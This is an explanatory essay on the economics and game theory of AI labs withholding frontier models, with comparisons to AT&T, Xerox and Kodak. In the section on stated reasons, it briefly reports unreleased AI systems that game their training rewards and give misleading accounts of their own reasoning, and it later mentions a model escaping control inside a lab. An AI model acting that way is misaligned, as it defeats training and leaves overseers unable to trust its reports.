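# The commercial cost of withholding frontier AI models, and what rivals do to it

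## What withholding a model means and what it can cost

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached at the time. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have mostly sold them soon after finishing them, through an app or an API (an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model for a fee). Offering a model to any paying customer is a general release. A lab withholds a finished model when it does not give it a general release, either for a time or permanently.

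Critics of withholding a model make two complaints, either of which can be true without the other. They say it is expensive, because the lab has paid to train a product it doesn't sell, and futile, because a competitor will soon release something comparable.

### Four forms

The mildest form of withholding is delay, in which the lab postpones general release until the model has passed more tests or better safeguards are ready, and then sells it as usual. In a restricted release, the lab offers the model only to chosen customers or partners, such as security firms that want to find holes in their own software before anyone else does.

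A lab can also sell a weaker version. This is sometimes a smaller model that the lab trained on the stronger one's outputs, a technique called distillation, and sometimes the same model with more safeguards. For example, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 share one model, but Fable adds safeguards in biology, cybersecurity and AI development, according to Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026).

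When a lab keeps a model for internal use only, nobody outside the lab gets it, but the lab's own staff may use it heavily, to write code or run experiments. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) defines such internally deployed models as ones that carry out privileged tasks within a lab. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how to govern internal use, found that "deploy" can usually mean more than public or commercial release.

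A lab can combine these forms or move from one to another. It may widen a restricted release into a general one after some months, or keep its strongest model internal while selling a model distilled from it. A lab that withholds a model can still release it later, but it can't undo the release of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, because it can't recall the copies.

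### Reasons, stated and suspected

Labs mostly cite safety as their reason for withholding a model, meaning either that people might misuse it or that it might behave unsafely whatever its user intends. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists weapons development, fraud and cyberattacks among the misuses that Anthropic warned investors about. On unsafe behavior, Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which draws on an Axios report about staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, describes unreleased systems that game the rewards in their training and produce misleading accounts of their own reasoning. Anthropic told Axios that it may hold back releases even at a commercial cost. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, it also said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Limiting a model to internal use prevents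 misuse by outsiders but leaves an unsafe model running on the lab's own systems.

AI researchers suspect other reasons as well. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from labs, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and asked what labs would do with models able to speed up AI research. In 12 interviews, researchers said labs would keep such a model to preserve their advantage, since selling it would speed up competitors too. Ten brought up scarce computing capacity, since chips that are serving customers can't be used for experiments. Six said the capability could spread, including through distillation, where rivals train their own models on the answers they buy. The sample is small (182 people were invited), and the answers are expectations rather than knowledge of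 any lab's deliberations. They do show that people in the field find the self-interested reasons at least as natural as the safety ones.

A lab's stated reason for restricting a model is hard to check because the same restriction can serve several purposes. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical analysis of release decisions, points out that controlled access protects subscription revenue, usage data and the lab's control over its platform, whether or not it makes anyone safer. This is a reason not to assume that every restriction is a commercial sacrifice. It doesn't show that keeping a model off the market altogether is profitable, because Commey compares controlled access with publishing the weights.

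### How a lab earns and raises money

Labs sell subscriptions to chatbots and coding tools, usually for a flat monthly fee. They also sell metered use through an API, charging by the amount of text the model reads and writes. Large companies sign enterprise contracts, which may combine the two and often run through a cloud provider. The mix differs a good deal between labs. Most of OpenAI's revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions in late 2024, according to Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business*. Anthropic took about $3.8 billion from metered use and $789 million from subscriptions in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which cites the prospectus for the company's initial public offering.

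Metered income can grow or shrink quickly. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, note that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time. They also note that five customers supplied roughly a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

The spending comes well before any of this income. A training run can take months and may fail. Computing capacity is the larger problem. Anthropic buys it 12 to 18 months ahead without knowing how much its customers will want, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that buying too much erodes a lab's margins, while buying too little sends customers to its rivals. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of spending, nearly all of it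 on computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Its revenue in the quarter that had just ended was $16.96 billion.

Anthropic has enough cash that it isn't living from one funding round to the next. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that by the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and still held more than $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. That capital backs bills that will come due later. Investors are betting that revenue will have grown enough by then to pay them, and a lab that withholds its best model gives investors a reason to wonder whether it will.

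Much of the reporting on this growth uses the run rate, which is a recent month's revenue times twelve or a recent quarter's times four. Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 gives a run rate of about $68 billion, but the company had booked only about $33 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The gap was proportionally as wide a year earlier. Weber and Renbarger (2025), in *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap*, put the run rate at about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and reported that the company projected $9 billion by the end of the year. Revenue for that year came to nearly $4.6 billion. These figures are all correct, but a run rate assumes that customers will keep buying at the latest pace, which customers with metered pricing aren't obliged to do.

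### Adding up the cost

The cost of withholding is the difference between what the lab earns and what it would have earned by releasing the model. Training costs stay out of the sum, since the lab has already spent that money either way. What remains is:

> Net cost = profit lost while the lab withholds the model + profit lost later from customers who left + dearer capital − offsets

The offsets are freed computing capacity, restricted sales, slower copying and avoided liability.

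Profit lost during the withholding is itself a small calculation:

> Profit lost = months withheld × (monthly revenue with the release − monthly revenue without it) × share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers

Accountants can find two of these quantities in a company's books, the revenue without the release and the share of revenue left after costs. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2026, or 66 cents after also deducting partner fees and marketing. Revenue with the release can only be guessed, usually from how sales changed after earlier launches, because the release didn't happen.

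Anthropic told investors that new models drive its usage and therefore its revenue, Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*. Models also age fast, so a lab that holds one back for half a year can't expect to make up all the missed sales afterwards. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Many customers would have kept paying for older models, though, so Anthropic would not have lost all of that revenue without the new ones.

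The revenue lost when customers leave is harder to estimate. A lab can see that a customer has stopped using its models, but it often can't see why, or whether the customer would have left anyway. Tech Brew's *the great compute crunch* (2026) reports that outages at Anthropic pushed some business customers to competitors. That is only limited evidence about withholding, because a missing new model doesn't stop customers' work the way an outage does. Each departure is costly because the lab also loses the growth in that customer's spending. By September 2026, Anthropic's customers of a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, according to figures in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

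When capital becomes more expensive, investors ask for more in return for the same money. Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. A lab raising $50 billion would give up 2.5 percent of itself at the higher valuation and about 3.3 percent at the lower one. That fall followed the disclosure of financial details, not a decision to withhold a model. Even when a lab does withhold a model, the effect on its valuation is hard to identify, because the valuation will also be moving for many other reasons.

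The offsets are mostly estimates, and the value of freed computing capacity is the hardest to estimate. One researcher told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of computing might replace $1,000,000 of researchers' salary, which would make internal use well worth the money. That figure is only an illustration, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides capacity between research and customers. The same chips could also be counted twice. The profit calculation already credits the lab with the serving costs it avoids, so the offset should include only what the freed chips are worth beyond their price. If the chips sit idle, the offset is negative, because the lab still pays rent on them. A lab in Anthropic's position, with more demand than it can serve, is unlikely to have idle chips. It will use them to run older models, which reduces the loss to the difference between what the old and new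 models earn on the same chips.

Restricted sales offset some of the revenue lost by withholding a model, and they are the only offset that appears plainly in the accounts, at least in the lab's own. Withholding also slows copying, which helps the lab if rivals would otherwise have trained on the model's answers, but those rivals would also have paid for access. Mint reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and adds that these probably include other labs training on its models' answers. Keeping those labs out means giving up their fees in exchange for a longer lead.

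Withholding a model can, in principle, reduce a company's liability. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes Anthropic's warning that it could face lawsuits over harm caused by its models. However, avoided lawsuits can't be observed, and a model that escapes control inside the lab can also lead to lawsuits.

Because so much of the sum rests on guesses, people working from the same accounts can reach very different totals. "Holding a model back is expensive", a startup founder told Field and colleagues, citing the need to raise another $20 billion every year. Researchers in ten of the 25 interviews expected this kind of financial pressure to push labs towards release. That is a reasonable default assumption for a lab that depends on selling access. In a particular case, though, the offsets could outweigh the losses and make withholding the profitable choice.

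### Expensive or futile

Whether withholding works depends on what the lab wanted the time for and on the rival lag, which is the time between one developer reaching a capability and another offering a comparable one. The calculations above don't settle the question. A lab might lose billions and keep a dangerous capability out of circulation for two years, or lose almost nothing and keep it out for two weeks.

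Commey models how long withholding a model keeps others from getting an adequate substitute. They may get one by several routes, including a competitor's release, theft, distillation and independent development. Each route has a rate, the average number of times per year that it would deliver a substitute. If the routes are independent, the rates add up, and the average wait for the first substitute is one divided by their sum. Suppose that a rival lab and an open-weight developer would each take a year on average. The combined rate is two per year, so the average wait is six months, and the chance that neither has delivered by then is about 37 percent. Real labs buy the same chips and read the same papers, so their arrival times are not really independent, and Commey lists the exclusion of such common shocks among the model's limits. Even so, every additional route shortens the delay that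 withholding can achieve.

The length of the delay also depends on who wants the model. A state agency may be able to steal it or buy access through intermediaries, while an amateur with bad intentions has to wait until somebody sells or gives away a comparable model. Withholding may therefore do little against the most capable adversaries but a good deal against casual ones. A few months may be enough if the lab gives software maintainers access to the model and they install their fixes before attackers find a substitute. Even a long delay does little more than postpone attacks if nobody uses the time to prepare.

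The cost also depends on whether rivals release their models, because customers who don't want to wait can switch to them. In lone withholding, one lab holds back while its rivals release. In joint withholding, all the frontier labs hold back models above an agreed level, so customers can't buy a better model from any of them. Each lab might prefer joint withholding to everyone releasing, yet do better still by releasing while the others wait. Economists call this a collective-action problem, in which each party gains by not cooperating, though all would gain if all cooperated.

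## Why one lab's choice depends on its rivals

Two labs face a collective-action problem only under certain combinations of gains and losses. Fairly small changes in those gains and losses can make the problem much easier to solve or leave it hopeless. Game theorists analyze this with a payoff table, which lists what each party gets under every combination of choices.

Suppose two labs have each finished a model with a dangerous capability, and each must release or withhold it without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are invented payoffs for one lab. Its rival's payoffs are the same with the roles swapped.

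| What the two labs do | Shared benefit of 10 | Shared benefit of 20 | An outsider ships anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both withhold | 4 | 14 | −6 |
| This lab withholds, its rival releases | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| This lab releases, its rival withholds | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If both labs release, each gets 0, the baseline. If both withhold, each gives up 6 in profit but gains a safety benefit, worth 10 in the first column, for a net gain of 4. A lab that withholds alone loses 10, because it misses the same sales and also loses customers to its rival. The rival picks up those customers and earns 9. The lab that withholds gets no safety benefit, on the assumption that anyone who wants to misuse the capability needs only one seller. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) lists reliable access to a capable model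 among the things a propagandist needs, and either lab's release would provide that.

### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and futility

In the first column, if the rival releases, this lab gets 0 by releasing and −10 by withholding. If the rival withholds, it gets 9 by releasing and 4 by withholding. Releasing is better either way, so both labs release and get 0, although each would have got 4 if both had withheld. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to withhold doesn't solve it, because each lab would gain 5 by breaking the promise while the other kept it.

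*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI development in general and claims that acceleration beats restraint whatever competitors do. If competitors hold back, it argues, the first lab to reach advanced capabilities may capture the entire market. This assumes that the 9 in the table is always larger than the payoff from joint restraint, but that payoff depends on how much the labs value the safety benefit.

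In the second column they value it at 20, and each lab gets 14 if both withhold. A lab that expects its rival to withhold now does better by withholding too (14 against 9), while a lab that expects its rival to release still does better by releasing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. It is stable for both labs to withhold or for both to release, and which outcome they reach depends on trust. With these numbers, a lab does better on average by withholding if it thinks the chance that its rival will withhold is above two thirds.

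*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. Withholding a model fits both descriptions, so this classification alone isn't enough to determine which game the labs are playing.

In the third column, a developer outside the pair releases a comparable model whatever the two labs do. Joint withholding then has no safety benefit, and each lab loses 6 by it. An agreement between the two can't fix this, because both would rather abandon it. A government that forced them to comply would only impose the loss on them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which compares a repeated two-player race with the prisoner's dilemma, calls this ordering of payoffs "deadlock".

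The "somebody" in "somebody else will release it anyway" can be the other lab or an outsider. An agreement with the other lab might work if that lab is the one that would release the model, but if an outsider would, the agreement has to include the outsider or slow it down.

In practice nobody knows whether an outsider will ship in time to matter. Suppose the benefit is 20 if no outsider ships and zero otherwise. Once the chance of an outsider shipping passes 25 percent, the expected benefit drops below 15 and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Past 70 percent, it drops below 6, and the labs would be better off if both released. Commey's arrival rates for substitutes are one way to estimate that chance.

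### What makes cooperation more likely

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out the general conditions for escaping such problems. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. By cooperation they mean that companies keep up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, which includes being willing to delay a release. Applied to withholding, their rule is that a lab should cooperate if

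> p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where p is the chance it gives to its rival withholding, a is its payoff if both withhold, b if it withholds alone, c if it releases alone and d if both release. Five conditions make cooperation more attractive, and each corresponds to one letter:

- More trust raises p. In the first column this achieves nothing, because even a lab that is certain of its rival compares 4 with 9. In the second it is all that's missing.
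- A larger gain from mutual cooperation raises a, which is the step from the first column to the second.
- A smaller loss from cooperating alone raises b. If the lone withholder in the second column lost 4 instead of 10, the trust it needed would fall from 67 percent to 44.
- A smaller gain from exploiting the other's restraint lowers c. If releasing alone earned 2 instead of 9, the first column would become a stag hunt, though one that needs 83 percent trust.
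- A larger loss when nobody cooperates lowers d. If both labs lost 5 whenever both released, 50 percent trust would be enough in the second column.

If the last condition is taken too far, the game becomes chicken. Suppose that, in the first column, simultaneous releases were so dangerous that each lab lost 15. A lab would then prefer to withhold and lose 10 if it was sure its rival would release, but it would still prefer to release if it expected its rival to withhold. Askell and colleagues note that more trust makes cooperation less attractive in games of this type. With these numbers, a lab would withhold only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to release.

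Askell and colleagues' conditions also suggest why cooperation is hard at the frontier. When labs are close together, each has more to gain from a rival's pause, and each knows this about the other. However, Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate advantage to being first, and they concede that this may not hold. A company that comes second can learn from the leader's research and from how the market responded, so it may lose little by waiting.

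### More than two teams, and what they know

The best-known formal model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

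The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. Against this, the team runs the extra risk whenever it would have won anyway, which with n equal teams happens one time in n. The teams stop cutting when gain and loss are equal:

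> s = μ / (e × n)

The chance of disaster is 1 − s, or zero if the formula gives an s of 1 or more. Safety falls with more teams or more enmity between them. It rises when capability matters more relative to risk-taking (a higher μ), because cutting corners then gains a team less ground.

In the model, the risk of disaster is higher when teams know about capabilities than when they know nothing. With two teams, enmity at 1 and μ at 2, the risk is zero if no team knows any capabilities, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if all capabilities are public. With five teams, the figures are 60, 67 and 67 percent, in the same order. When capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows. At full enmity, a team that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster.

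These results have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and capability counts for a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. When enmity is low and capability counts for little (low μ), it can also be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

If the race model is applied to withholding, s stands for the care a lab takes with an AI model before selling it, including the time it spends testing. The race model's main weakness is that Armstrong and colleagues assume one race with one winner, while real labs sell a series of models and the runner-up has customers too. In more recent work, their result on the number of competitors has held up better than their result on what competitors know.

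### Models of 2025 and 2026

Most recent theory concerns how fast labs develop models, not whether they sell them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoffs. It models the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. When three labs race, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. When they follow a common rule on how much computing goes to research, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. These figures are illustrative, since both the 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The qualitative result is more useful for understanding withholding, because it shows that when one lab alone adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of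 the way and the industry gets only part of the risk reduction.

Gan also finds that each lab races harder when there are more labs. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. They also find that above a critical market size, firms race towards artificial general intelligence even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. All these models include a prize for arriving first, so their agreement about the effect of more labs isn't independent confirmation, but it does suggest that the result doesn't depend on one set of equations.

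There is less research on release itself. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a lab that decides when software defenders and attackers get its new model. Attackers only need to find a flaw and exploit it, whereas defenders have to find it, write a patch, test it and wait for users to install it. Giving both sides the model at once therefore doesn't help the defenders, but giving it to the defenders first does. The lab weighs that gain against the cost of delaying general release, and a period of early access is the best choice across the range of capabilities the paper covers. The paper doesn't include a rival lab, though. A competitor that sold a comparable model during the early-access period would end the defenders' head start.

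*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models deployment by a leader and a follower. A developer that waits longer has more time for safety research but may lose first place. This is closer to the decision to withhold a model, though the developers compete in a one-off race to artificial general intelligence rather than for months of subscriptions and API fees.

### Objections to the table

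The most important objection is that labs face this choice again with every new generation of models. A lab that releases today can expect its rival to do the same next time. Using the payoffs in the first column, suppose that both labs withhold until one releases, and that both release in every round after that. Releasing first earns a lab 9 once and then nothing, while if both keep withholding, each earns 4 every round. Withholding is the better choice as long as a lab values the next round at 56 percent or more of the current one. Askell and colleagues make the general point that repetition can give a prisoner's dilemma the payoffs of a stag hunt.

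*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment and see each other's progress. A disaster ends both firms' profits, and its likelihood depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, both firms race because they make more money that way than if both held back. If the risk is high enough, a firm gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. In between, racing and restraint are both stable. In one example from this middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up with about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start, and even that small loss is enough to make it race.

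In their main model, two evenly matched firms that start level with safety research can sustain restraint whenever it pays them better than racing. In the middle range, the threat of a permanent race is enough to keep them restrained. This is much more hopeful than the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but it depends on the firms noticing a breach quickly. When they can hide their internal models for a time, restraint is harder to sustain because a firm that cheats builds a lead before its rival reacts. Similarly, in the table, a lab that could release unnoticed for one extra round would have to value the next round at about 75 percent of the current one, instead of 56 percent, for restraint to hold.

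Armstrong and colleagues analyze a single race, in which knowing a rival's position only helps a lab judge how careful it can be and still win. Fudenberg and Koh let labs respond to one another, so the same knowledge lets them punish cheating. The second case is closer to how labs sell models. A lab can't hide a general release but can easily hide internal use, so an agreement not to sell would be easier to police than an agreement not to build. The threat of punishment stops working if a lab believes that its next model will put it permanently ahead, because it then has no reason to fear what rivals do in later rounds.

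The labs' products also differ, and a customer who has built software around one lab's models may not leave over a few months' delay. If no customers moved at all, a lone withholder in the first column would lose 6 instead of 10, and a lone releaser would gain nothing. That alone turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt with a trust threshold of 60 percent. Weaker competition reduces the temptation to cheat, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model it also makes joint restraint more expensive. When a rival's progress does little harm to a firm's profits, racing together is more lucrative, so the risk has to be higher to justify restraint.

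Some customers may pay for safety, but a reputation for caution would change the first column only if it were worth more than 5 to a lab that withholds alongside its rival, and more than 10 to one that withholds alone. The lab would have to earn that from older models, since it isn't selling the new one. Askell and colleagues expect markets to reward safer products when buyers can judge them, but they doubt that buyers of advanced AI can. Much of the harm would also fall on people who didn't buy the product.

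A lab does bear some of the harm itself, through lawsuits, fines or damage to its own business. As with reputation, an expected penalty of more than 5 for releasing makes withholding the better reply to a rival that withholds, and one of more than 10 makes withholding better whatever the rival does. Smaller penalties can still matter. In the race game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, two players who are always safe earn 59 each over the whole game, and two who are always unsafe earn 68 each, multiplied by their chance of escaping a disaster of their own. Once that disaster is more than about 13 percent likely, both would do better being safe, although the unsafe choice still earns more in any single round. A private risk of that size gives the players a reason to want an agreement but doesn't make them keep it. Penalties also deter the worst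 outcomes least reliably, because a company can't lose more than it owns, and Askell and colleagues expect this to lead companies to give too little weight to catastrophes.

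## AT&amp;T, Xerox and Kodak: technology held back before AI

Companies kept new technology off the market long before there were AI labs. Three often-cited American cases are AT&T's answering machine, Xerox's personal computer and Kodak's digital camera. The history is more complicated than the popular accounts, in which each firm invented an important technology, hid it and suffered for it, and "withholding" barely describes what Xerox and Kodak did.

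### AT&T's answering machine

AT&T held a monopoly on the American telephone network, and by the mid-1930s its research arm, Bell Labs, had a working answering machine. It grew out of the telegraphone, which the Danish engineer Valdemar Poulsen invented in 1898 to record sound magnetically on steel wire. At Bell Labs, Clarence Hickman replaced the wire with thin steel tape and repositioned the magnet's poles. In a 1978 letter reproduced in Brady's *Clarence Hickman #2*, he recalled that this cut the recording speed from about six feet per second to nine inches per second. For six months in 1934, callers to Bell Labs heard a recorded message and could leave one of their own, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Spread of the Answering Machine Got Put on Hold*.

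AT&T's executives feared that people would use the telephone less if they thought they might be recorded. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, gives two reasons. Businessmen might worry that a recorded conversation could undo a written contract, and other callers might have something indecent or dishonest to hide. The article cites an estimate that about two thirds of all calls were of the second kind. Smithsonian magazine reports a claim that AT&T could have lost up to a third of its business, and traces it to the company that was trying to sell the telegraphone. Neither figure appears to be based on measurement.

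AT&T could hold back other firms' answering machines as well as its own, because it decided what customers could attach to its lines. *Crossed Wires and Missing Connections* (1995) reports that phonograph-based machines had been available in the United States since the early 1920s, but that AT&T's opposition confined them to large firms' private telephone systems. For some years AT&T and its regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), specifically banned other companies' machines. Recording History's *AT&T's Response* adds that AT&T offered a substitute from 1936, forwarding customers' calls to a switchboard where an operator wrote down the messages.

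After the Second World War, regulators loosened the rules, partly through the FCC's *Use of Recording Devices in Connection With Telephone Service* (1947). A machine called the Electronic Secretary appeared in 1949. Morton's *Answering Machines* reports that AT&T's local operating companies began leasing answering machines in 1950. AT&T's own Peatrophone followed in 1951, 17 years after the Bell Labs trial. It ran on two phonograph turntables, according to Invention & Technology's *The Answering Machine* (2000), so AT&T didn't use the tape it had developed. AT&T still won a ruling over a rival's answering devices in 1954, History of Computer Communications reports, and Morton writes that most local companies stopped enforcing the remaining restrictions only after AT&T's breakup in 1984.

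AT&T had no such power over tape recorders, and the delay there was much shorter. According to the notes to *The Rusty Ribbon* (Morton, 1993), a German journal described the Magnetophon, which used coated tape, in November 1935. In the United States, the Brush Development Company was making a steel-tape recorder by 1939. *Magnetic Recording Equipment* (Begun, 1949) calls it the country's first commercially successful magnetic recorder, but Begun led Brush's research and was not a neutral source. Ampex introduced its professional Model 200 in 1948 with the help of a technician who had brought a Magnetophon home from Germany, according to the Computer History Museum's *1935*.

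AT&T's loss is hard to estimate. The collapse in telephone use that it feared never came. Some local companies defied AT&T and found that renting out answering machines was good business, according to Recording History's *Expanding Use of the Answering Machine in the 1950s*. AT&T therefore gave up perhaps 15 years of rentals, in what was then a small market for expensive machines. The whole tape industry should not be counted as part of the loss, because Bell Labs was working with solid steel, which MIT Technology Review's *Making Steel Speak* (1998) names as the main reason magnetic recording took half a century to catch on. The antitrust settlement that AT&T signed in 1956 would also have kept it out of most businesses other than regulated telephone service.

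AT&T withheld magnetic recording from consumers but published much of the knowledge behind it. Hickman described his method in *Sound Recording on Magnetic Tape* (1937), and visitors to the New York World's Fair could try a demonstration recorder built by Bell Labs. This conflicts with the popular account, repeated in Gizmodo's *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years*, that AT&T concealed Hickman's work until the historian Mark Clark found his notebook in the company archives. Begun notes that Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, also made a steel-tape recorder in 1940 for voice training and weather announcements, which is hard to reconcile with Morton's statement that AT&T's research led to no commercial product until after the war. *Suppressing Innovation*, Clark's 1993 article in the journal *Technology and Culture*, does say that management hid the laboratory's successes,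 but the evidence fits his narrower claim better, that AT&T "refused to develop magnetic recording for consumer use".

### Xerox's Alto and its laser printer

In 1973 researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) built the Alto, a single-user computer with a mouse, a screen that could show pages as they would print, and a network connection. Xerox made about 2,000 of them, mostly for its own offices and for universities.

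The Alto cost more than $10,000 to build, at a time when few offices had a use for a computer on every desk. Xerox's sales force leased copiers and had no experience selling computers. In *Fumbling the Future* (1988), Douglas Smith and Robert Alexander describe how Xerox chose a cheaper word processor over a plan to sell a version of the Alto. They blame the company's finances and internal politics more than any fear of losing copier sales.

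Xerox began selling a successor to the Alto, the Star, in 1981. Each workstation cost around $16,500, and an office also needed servers and a printer. IBM launched its much cruder personal computer that year for about a tenth of the price. Apple followed the Star with the Lisa in 1983, which cost almost $10,000 and also sold badly. It then released the Macintosh in 1984 at $2,495. No one had sold many computers of this kind until the Macintosh, 11 years after the Alto.

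Steve Jobs and his engineers saw PARC's work in 1979 under a deal that let Xerox buy 100,000 Apple shares before they were publicly traded. The story that Apple stole the idea leaves out this deal. Apple's Lisa and Macintosh projects had already begun, but the visit influenced their design. Xerox sued Apple in 1989, and a court threw out most of the case.

Xerox lost its chance to lead in personal computers, but it is far from clear that the company could have taken that chance in 1973. Much of the progress from the Alto to the Macintosh came from Moore's law, the steady fall in the cost of computing power. If the Alto had gone on sale straight away, it would probably have failed as the Star did several years later.

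The same research center also produced a technology that Xerox did sell. Gary Starkweather, a Xerox engineer, thought of writing an image onto a copier's drum with a laser, and built a working printer at PARC in the early 1970s. Xerox launched the 9700 printer in 1977, a year after IBM delivered its own laser printer. Laser printing became a business worth billions of dollars for Xerox, and by most accounts repaid everything the company had spent on PARC. The laser printer suited a copier company because it used copier parts, the existing sales force could sell it, and customers paid for the pages they printed. Even so, Xerox concentrated on large machines and left the desktop market to Hewlett-Packard and Canon, whose LaserJet came out in 1984.

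### Kodak's digital camera

In 1975 Steven Sasson, an engineer at Kodak, built what was probably the first self-contained digital camera. It weighed about eight pounds, took 23 seconds to record a 10,000-pixel black-and-white picture onto a cassette, and needed a television to display it.

Kodak made most of its money from film, photographic paper and processing chemicals, none of which the new camera used. By Sasson's account, managers asked why anyone would want to look at pictures on a television, and he estimated that the technology would take 15 to 20 years to compete with film. That estimate was about right. Digital cameras first went on general sale around 1990. Kodak introduced its own in 1991, a professional model that cost about $20,000.

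The case that Kodak held back is stronger for a later camera. In 1989 Sasson and a colleague, Robert Hills, built a digital camera with more than a million pixels that looked and worked much like a modern one. Sasson has said that the marketing department could have sold it but didn't want to hurt film sales. Even then, Kodak took only about two years to start selling a comparable camera.

Kodak did not hide the 1975 camera either, since the patent it received in 1978 was public. Kodak owned over a thousand digital imaging patents, which together brought in more than $3 billion in the decade or so before its bankruptcy. Sasson's first patent had expired by 1997, although popular accounts often credit it with those billions. Kodak also became a large seller of digital cameras, ranking first in the United States in 2005.

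Kodak still filed for bankruptcy in January 2012. Willy Shih, who had run its consumer digital business, argued in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (2016) that its managers had seen the change coming. Film was very profitable because few companies could manufacture color film, but digital cameras were not, because almost any electronics company could buy the parts. Camera phones then took most of the digital camera market. Kodak would have lost its film profits even if it had moved faster, though that might have given it more time to find another business.

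### The replacement effect and pre-emption

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the classic explanation for this kind of reluctance in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A firm with a profitable product gains less from a better one than a newcomer does, because some of the new profit only replaces the old. Economists call this the replacement effect. The following numbers are invented and show each firm's total profit before development costs.

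| Who develops the new product | Incumbent's profit | Entrant's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 |
| The incumbent | 120 | 0 |
| The entrant | 40 | 50 |

Suppose development costs 45. An incumbent that doesn't fear competition won't spend 45 to go from 100 to 120. An entrant starts from nothing, so it will spend 45 to gain 50. The entrant therefore develops the product, even though it would be worth more in the incumbent's hands.

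Arrow assumed that the incumbent was safe from competitors. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped this assumption in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982). If an entrant is about to develop the product, the incumbent earns 120 if it patents the product first and 40 if the entrant does. The patent is therefore worth 80 to the incumbent and 50 to the entrant, so the incumbent would outbid the entrant for it. This holds whenever one firm alone earns more than two competing firms would earn together (here 120 against 90), which is usually the case.

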